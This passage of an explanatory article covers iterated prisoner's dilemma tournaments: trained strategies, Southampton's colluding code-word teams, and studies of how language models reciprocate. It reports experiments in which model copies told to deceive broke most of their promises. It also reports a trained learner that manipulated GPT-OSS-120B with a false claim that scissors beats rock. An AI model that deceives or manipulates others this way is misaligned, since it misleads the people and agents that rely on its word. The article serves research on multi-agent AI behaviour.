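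When both players have a 1% error rate, a match of average length contains about three mistakes, and one is enough to make two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting. With these errors, average cooperation fell from 75% to 65%. The winner cooperated in 61% of its moves and tit-for-tat in 70%. Knight and colleagues caution that this is not quite a fair test of the original entries, because the entrants might have planned for errors if the rules had included them.

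Stewart and Plotkin held a small tournament in 2012 to test zero-determinant strategies, which force a fixed relation between the two players' payoffs. In a tournament that combined their programs with Axelrod's, ZD-GTFT-2, a generous zero-determinant strategy, won with 2.834 points per round. Generous tit-for-tat came third with 2.819, just ahead of ordinary tit-for-tat with 2.812. The zero-determinant strategies were scattered through the ranking.

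In the field of 272, k42r did better than any other original entry. The library's programs cooperated less than Axelrod's entrants, and average cooperation was only 63%. When the researchers added noise to this larger field, the best original program came fifth with 1% of moves flipped and third with 5%. Some of the 1980 entries may have been too elaborate for the friendly field they entered but well suited to a harsher one.

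### How trained strategies gain points

Automated training produced eleven of the top 16 programs in the field of 272. *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Harper, Knight and colleagues, 2017) describes the training, which took several general designs, including lookup tables and small neural networks, and searched for the settings that scored best against the library's other strategies. The field's winner, EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2, is a table of 64 responses. It bases each move on the opponent's first two moves and both players' last two.

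In a tournament of 176 strategies, repeated 50,000 times, trained strategies took the first 11 places. EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 averaged 2.955 points per round. In a typical tournament, it outscored only about 48 of its 175 opponents head to head, while the unconditional defector outscored about 162 but was not among the top 15 on total points. The best strategies didn't defect first, cooperated fully with other strong players, and made their extra points against weaker ones.

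For example, the moves of PSO Gambler Mem1, one of the simpler trained strategies, depend only on the last round. It always cooperates after mutual cooperation and never cooperates after a round in which it alone defected. It cooperates 52% of the time after the opponent alone defected and 12% of the time after mutual defection. If it retaliates and the opponent responds by cooperating, it keeps defecting until the opponent defects too, whereas a tit-for-tat player would go back to cooperating.

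Against an opponent that chooses each move by tossing a coin, tit-for-tat averages 2.25 points per round. PSO Gambler Mem1 soon settles into defecting against this opponent in about 80% of rounds and averages about 2.7, almost half a point more than tit-for-tat, while the opponent averages 1.2. Against tit-for-tat, which is nice and retaliates, PSO Gambler Mem1 cooperates throughout and both players average 3, as two tit-for-tat players would.

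This advantage depends on having weak opponents to exploit, which helps explain why no trained strategy could win Axelrod's tournament when it was the only newcomer. The trained strategies also benefited from training against many of the opponents they later met. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) tested 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments of random size and membership, and trained strategies still took most of the top places in those without noise. But the opponents came from the same library, so strategies from outside it would be a harder test.

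*A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020) reports that tit-for-tat typically finished about a third of the way down the ranking in tournaments with no noise and a fixed match length.

### Old and new advice

Axelrod drew four pieces of advice from his tournaments. The 2024 study proposed five of its own:

| Axelrod | Glynatsi, Knight and Harper |
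|---|---|
| Do not be envious by trying to outscore the opponent | Be a little envious |
| Do not be the first to defect | Do not be the first to defect if there is no noise or matches are long |
| Return both cooperation and defection | Retaliate readily in short matches and be generous when there is noise |
| Do not be too clever | Cleverness is fine |
| | Adapt to how cooperative the field is |

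The two lists conflict on envy and cleverness. Axelrod warned against elaborate schemes to exploit opponents, and they did badly in his tournaments. Among the library's more varied programs, the winners were often complicated ones that exploited some opponents and cooperated with others. Envy helps only when it is selective. Extortion strategies try to take the larger share from everyone, so they miss full cooperation with strong players.

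The newer advice on defecting first depends on match length. Glynatsi and Knight found that defectors came to dominate once the chance of a match ending after each round reached about 10%. Tit-for-tat against itself remains an equilibrium until that chance exceeds a third. Defectors probably succeed below that threshold in these tournaments because many of their opponents do not retaliate.

The evidence for generosity is mixed. Winners often forgave about half of the defections against them. But across all strategies, those that forgave more tended to finish lower in every type of tournament. This effect was much weaker in tournaments with fixed-length matches and noise than in those without noise. Moderate forgiveness fits both findings better than a general rule to be generous.

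The advice to adapt comes from the finding that winners tended to cooperate about as often as the average player in their tournament. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that this could explain tit-for-tat's early success, because a player who copies each opponent ends up cooperating at close to the average rate without having to know that rate. However, the finding is a correlation, so it would be risky to design a program only to match the average. A program could do that by cooperating at random, but it would give its opponents no reason to cooperate.

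### Entries that recognised their own team

For the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's book on the tournaments, organisers held new contests in 2004 and 2005 and allowed each entrant to submit several programs. A team from the University of Southampton used this rule to win in 2004. Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007), in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma tournament*, explain how their programs worked:

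1. Each program began every match with a fixed sequence of moves that served as a code word, whatever its opponent did.
2. If an ordinary member recognised a team leader's code word, it cooperated for the rest of the match while the leader defected.
3. If two ordinary members recognised each other, both cooperated.
4. If an ordinary member did not recognise its opponent, it defected from then on.

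The team's programs used defections in the opening moves to signal their identity, but a tit-for-tat opponent would classify these as ordinary defections and retaliate. Noise in the contest could also garble the code words, so the team used error-correcting codes from communications engineering, which let the programs recognise each other even if a few of the opening moves had gone wrong.

After the opening, a leader earned 5 points per round from each helper, while rivals could earn at most 1. The team entered four groups of 28 programs, or 112 of the 223 entries. (A 2004 news report, Grossman's *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma*, gave the number as 60.) *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Slany and Kienreich, lists Southampton programs in the top three places in the league without noise. The best scored 117,057 points, compared with 100,611 for grim trigger,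 the best program outside the team. Many of the helpers finished at the bottom.

In the team's own experiments, one leader and four helpers played in a field with 18 other programs, with one move in ten going wrong. The leader averaged 2.57 points per round, while an ordinary tit-for-tat player in the same field averaged 2.10. The leader also played tit-for-tat against every program outside its team, so the difference came from the helpers. The leader or one of its helpers won 96% of these tournaments.

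With enough helpers, even a poor player can win. Slany and Kienreich, who entered teams of their own, worked out how many it takes. Suppose a field has 100 players. The best independent player averages 3 points per round against everyone except the helpers, while the leader averages only 2.5. If each helper gives the leader 5 per round and holds everyone else to 1, the leader needs 12 helpers to win:

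- The leader averages (88 × 2.5 + 12 × 5)/100 = 2.80.
- The independent player averages (88 × 3 + 12 × 1)/100 = 2.76.

The rules allowed this, and Graham Kendall, who organised the contest, told Grossman that preventing collusion would be impossible. Judging a team by its average instead of its best member would remove the reward for sacrificing helpers, but not always the advantage of working together. In the noisy experiments, the five team members averaged 2.35, while the best outsider averaged 2.22. The team members could keep cooperating through errors that disrupted everyone else. Some researchers had proposed removing the lowest scorer after each round-robin and starting again. This reduced the team's share of wins to 55%, but it still won most often.

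In 2005 the organisers limited each institution to 20 programs, and more entrants submitted teams. Slany and Kienreich's team won the league without noise, and Southampton's won the noisy one. APavlov won the league for single entries, 1.2% ahead of Slany and Kienreich's OmegaTitForTat. OmegaTitForTat is a version of tit-for-tat that breaks out of alternating defections and stops cooperating with opponents that seem to move at random. It later came third in Knight and colleagues' field of 272, without other programs helping it.

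Slany and Kienreich at first suspected that APavlov had secret helpers, because two of the lowest-scoring entries kept cooperating while it defected. But both entries did the same against OmegaTitForTat, which Slany and Kienreich had written and knew had no helpers in that league. They concluded that their suspicion was most likely wrong, since a badly designed program can be as easy to exploit as a deliberate helper.

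## Reciprocity in language models

Researchers have to work out a language model's response rule from how it plays, because they can't read the rule in code, as they can with a tournament program. In a typical experiment, the model receives the payoffs and the history of the game as text and replies with an action.

### Estimating the rule

As with a reactive strategy, the two numbers to estimate are p, how often the model cooperates after its opponent cooperated, and q, how often it cooperates after its opponent defected. A model may also respond to moves before the last one, so p and q are averages that may not fully describe its rule.

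A player's overall cooperation rate is not enough to establish whether it reciprocates. Against opponents that never defect first, tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation both produce 100% cooperation. Adding a few defectors does not solve the problem. Suppose one player uses tit-for-tat, while another cooperates with a 91% chance in every round, whatever its opponent does. If each plays ten rounds against each of nine unconditional cooperators and one unconditional defector, the tit-for-tat player cooperates in 91 of its 100 rounds, and the other player does too, on average.

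| | Tit-for-tat | 91% cooperator |
|---|---|---|
| **Overall cooperation** | 91% | 91% |
| **After the opponent cooperated** | 81 of 81 rounds | about 74 of 81 |
| **After the opponent defected** | 0 of 9 rounds | about 8 of 9 |

The two players treat a defector in opposite ways, but their behavior differs in only nine of the 100 rounds. An experiment therefore needs several kinds of opponent and many rounds that follow a defection.

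Some experiments leave q unknown because the model's partners never defect. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) had a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, play 100 rounds with a fixed partner and 100 with partners it was told would change. It cooperated every time, and its score of exactly 3 points per round means that its partners did too. People in the study that Gao and Raffo used for comparison cooperated 56.1% of the time with fixed partners and 28.5% with changing ones.

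Self-play can make a language model's cooperation look unconditional when it depends on the opponent. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026), three models with 32 to 72 billion parameters cooperated in all 50 rounds against copies of themselves. Against Llama-3-8B, which nearly always defected, each cooperated in no more than about three rounds.

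### Conditional rates for 25 models

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, April 2026) reports both conditional rates for 25 models from seven developers. The models range from GPT-4o Mini, released in 2024, to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Ten of the study's 38 games test cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. In these, the models played against 13 fixed programs, among them tit-for-tat, grim trigger, win-stay-lose-shift and a random player. The prompts replaced "cooperate" and "defect" with neutral letters and stated the number of rounds.

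Overall cooperation ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. Affonso's main text describes four profiles, and the supplement adds intermediate ones:

| Model | Overall | After cooperation (p) | After defection (q) | Affonso's profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | Strict reciprocator |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% | Strict reciprocator |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% | 68.5% | 5.1% | Strict reciprocator |
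| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% | Grudge-holder |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | Grudge-holder |
| DeepSeek R1 | 36.6% | 50.7% | 22.8% | Moderate reciprocator |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 14.3% | 22.2% | Anti-reciprocator |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | Unconditional defector |

Most of the models reciprocated to some degree, and Claude Opus 4.6 came close to tit-for-tat. Llama 3.3 70B was the only one that cooperated more after a defection than after cooperation.

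The "grudge-holder" label is doubtful. Affonso gives it to models that forgave fewer than 3% of defections, and likens them to grim trigger. But tit-for-tat doesn't forgive defections either. The two strategies differ only when a defector resumes cooperating, after which tit-for-tat cooperates again and grim trigger does not. A grudge would therefore lower p, not q. The gap between the groups is also tiny in places, since Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated after about 8 of 179 defections and Gemini 3 Pro after about 5 of 181. GPT-4.1 meets the published thresholds for a grudge-holder, but Affonso lists it as a strict reciprocator.

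In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues ran a test that distinguishes between the two rules. The opponent defected once and then cooperated for the rest of the game. Like a grim trigger player, GPT-4 never cooperated again after the defection. But when the prompt mentioned that the other player could make mistakes, GPT-4 resumed cooperating.

The overall cooperation rates in Affonso's study are hard to compare because the models faced different opponents. Nine of the larger models played only fixed programs, while the other 16 also played each other and themselves. Claude Opus 4.6's opponents had cooperated in the previous round 72% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5's. If Haiku had faced the same mix of moves as Opus and responded to each type of move at its own observed rates, it would have cooperated in about 51% of rounds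 after the first, instead of 37%. Part of the gap between the two models therefore comes from their opponents' moves, although those moves also depended on how each model played.

### The last round

A known last round can separate agents that reciprocate only to profit from future rounds from those that think help deserves help.

| Model | Cooperation in round 9 | Cooperation in round 10 |
|---|---|---|
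| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.1% | 0.0% |

People typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the last round of such games. Affonso suggests that Claude Opus 4.6 treats cooperation as worthwhile in itself, but acknowledges that the model may not have applied backward induction. Gemini 3 Pro's sudden switch is easier to interpret because it shows that the model took the end of the game into account.

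The last round also distorts the conditional rates. A player who used tit-for-tat for nine rounds against a cooperator and then defected would have a p of 8/9, or 89%. If Gemini 3 Pro's opponents cooperated about as often in round 9 as in earlier rounds, leaving out its last move would raise its p from 78% to about 87%.

These figures may not hold for later models. Among OpenAI's small models, overall cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3.

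### Mistakes and misread opponents

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, tested how a model handles execution errors by having copies of Gemma 3 12B play 30 rounds with one move in ten flipped. They then checked which programs in the Axelrod-Python library best predicted the model's intended moves. When the players could not communicate, the best matches included unforgiving variants of tit-for-tat, such as one that answers each defection with two. After mutual defection, the model tried to return to cooperation only 9% of the time.

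When the players could send each other a message after each round, that figure rose to 22%, and more forgiving versions of tit-for-tat became the best matches. Players can use messages to explain that a defection was a mistake, which their moves alone can't show, but they can also lie. Copies instructed to deceive broke 84% of their promises to cooperate.

A model that tries to identify its opponent's policy can go wrong in another way. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) studied a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, which writes out its reasoning before it chooses. They stopped the text after each sentence and measured how likely the model was to name each of five opponent types, and how likely it was to defect. The game used the standard payoffs, and the prompt gave a 70% chance of another round, just above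 the two-thirds needed to make cooperation the best response to tit-for-tat.

Against tit-for-tat, reasoning made the model's choices worse. Its probability of cooperating fell from 71% before reasoning to 35% after. The model identified its opponent correctly only about half the time, and in 95% of the rounds where it ended with the wrong answer, it had reached the right one earlier in its reasoning.

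The model misidentified its opponent partly because of its own defections. It saw only the last ten rounds, and ten rounds of mutual defection look the same whether the opponent plays tit-for-tat or always defects. As these rounds accumulated, the model increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for unconditional defection, and its probability of defecting rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 73% in the last ten. It could have checked by cooperating once, which gives up 1 point against an unconditional defector and makes a tit-for-tat player cooperate in the next round.

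Against an unconditional cooperator, this model usually identified its opponent's strategy and defected, so it was not following tit-for-tat itself. Like the agents that model their opponents, it sought the best response to a policy, and it cooperated only when it predicted that cooperating would increase its payoff.

### A tournament and a comparison with people

In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) entered language models in a tournament with 240 classical strategies. Matches either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5% chance of ending after each round. The researchers report that the models matched or beat the best classical strategies and tended to cooperate first, retaliate against defection and sometimes forgive it.

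Ten people and the study's best model also played against opponents that changed strategy partway through a game. These results are unreliable. According to the results table, the model needed 3.7 rounds to adjust and the people 5.4, but the introduction describes the models as slower than people. The table also lists the model as earning 4.25 points per round against fixed strategies while cooperating in 81% of rounds. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who cooperates that often can earn at most about 3.4 points per round.

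### Training a model to reciprocate

Small agents that learn only from their own payoffs usually end up defecting against each other. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) found that the same happens to language models, even though the models start out more cooperative. They trained several models by ordinary reinforcement learning against copies of themselves in three games, and all of them became greedy.

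The first game was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with its name removed and the actions labelled A and B. In the second, two players divided hats, books and balls that could be worth more to one of them than to the other. The third, Trust-and-Split, added private information and messages. Each player received a secret hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand valued each of ten coins at 10 points, and the other valued each at 1. The players exchanged messages and then both stated how many coins they wanted. They could earn the most in total by being honest about their hands and letting whoever valued the coins more take them.

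To get cooperation, the researchers adapted a method called *Advantage Alignment*. An agent's *advantage* in a round, A₁, is how much better it does from then on than in comparable games, and A₂ is the same quantity for its opponent. Ordinary training reinforces an action in proportion to A₁. Advantage Alignment uses

A₁(t) + βγA₂(t) × [γA₁(t − 1) + γ²A₁(t − 2) + …],

where β sets the strength of the added term and γ gives older rounds less weight. For the prisoner's dilemma, β was 0.5 and γ was 0.9.

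Suppose cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 4 for its opponent, and only the previous round matters. If the agent's advantage in that round was 2, the added term is 0.45 × 4 × 1.8 = 3.24. Adding the agent's own −1 gives 2.24, so training makes cooperation more likely. If the agent's previous advantage was −2, the total is −4.24, and training makes cooperation less likely. The agent learns to help its opponent after a round that went well for the agent and to withhold help after one that went badly.

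Reciprocity is therefore partly built into the training signal, although nobody tells the agent which actions count as cooperation. With β set to 0, every run ended in greedy play. The method requires the opponent's rewards during training but not afterwards.

The agents, all based on Qwen 2.5 7B, played half of their training games against their current selves and half against earlier versions. In the prisoner's dilemma they cooperated with each other and with unconditional cooperators, and lost only the first round to unconditional defectors. In Trust-and-Split they averaged 41.6 points per round with each other, compared with 27.5 for two greedy agents and about 50 for full cooperation.

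Piche and colleagues describe the resulting behaviour as tit-for-tat. In one example, an agent answered a greedy proposal with one of its own and returned to cooperation after its opponent did. But the agents also took advantage of generosity, earning 134 points per round against 103 for an unconditional cooperator in the game with hats and books. In each of the two splitting games, two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play.

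The most demanding test froze one model and trained another to earn as much as possible against it. Such a learner may find weaknesses that a fixed list of opponents would miss. Playing Trust-and-Split against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, the learner began to win after about 50 training steps. One tactic was to claim that scissors beat rock and that it therefore deserved the coins, and the larger model accepted this. Another learner exploited GPT-5 Nano in a single run. GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5 Nano were both set to reason only briefly, so they might have done better with more time. When the frozen opponent was an agent trained with Advantage Alignment, the learner found no way to exploit it and ended up cooperating.

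### Whether the models use shared categories

In most of these experiments, the prompt already matches the opponent's actions to the model's own by giving them the same labels. Affonso's prompts might call both players' options J and F, and the prompts in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) call them A and B. To play tit-for-tat, a model only has to find the opponent's last letter in the text and repeat it.

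Reciprocating is harder in Piche and colleagues' splitting games. Asking for all ten coins is cooperative for the player with the winning hand but greedy for the other, so a model cannot reciprocate by copying its opponent's number. The researchers instructed an untrained model to play tit-for-tat. For the prisoner's dilemma, the prompt told it to answer A with A and B with B, and its play resembled tit-for-tat. For the splitting games, the prompt defined cooperation as giving each item to whoever valued it more, and the model did not cooperate reliably. It may have had trouble judging the opponent's proposal from the opponent's side, but the additional arithmetic and longer instructions in these games could also explain the result.

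The trained agents retaliated when an opponent with the losing hand asked for too many coins. This is consistent with a role swap, but the agents' own low payoffs could explain it more simply. A greedy proposal lowers the agent's payoff, and an agent could retaliate after any bad round without classifying the proposal, as consequentialist conditional cooperators do.

Changing the labels can greatly affect behaviour. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square" and kept the payoffs the same, cooperation in self-play fell from 89–100% to 36–52% in the three larger models. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) changed only how the prompt presented the player's persona, and cooperation between two copies of GPT-5.2 fell from 98.2% to 23.0%. Against four fixed opponents, the same change shifted cooperation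 by only 27 percentage points on average, probably because two copies react to each other's defections. But *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) replaced "king" and "peasant" with neutral names in a game about a shared resource, and neither of the two models tested changed its behaviour.

In both prisoner's dilemma experiments, the model's options still had the same labels as the opponent's. A stricter test would rule out copying letters by calling the model's options J and F and the opponent's Q and X, so that only the payoffs showed which action corresponded to which.

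Lekeas and Stamatopoulos trained a simple classifier on Llama-3-8B's internal activity to tell whether the opponent had been cooperating or defecting, and it was right every time at every layer. But the opponent had made the same move throughout each history, so the classifier may have detected only a repeated word.

With neutral labels, the model's most likely next action was the action that filled the history. The model may have been copying its opponent, but both players had always made the same move in those histories, so a model that repeated its own last action would behave identically. The programs `k92r = j` and `k92r = ja` also behave identically when J and JA are equal.

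These results therefore do not show how a language model represents its opponent. To find out, researchers could use histories in which the two players' moves differ, train a classifier to read the model's own last move, and test it on the opponent's. If the classifier worked on both, the model would have patterns similar to the mirror-like ones found in small networks. The model would also need a separate record of who made which move.
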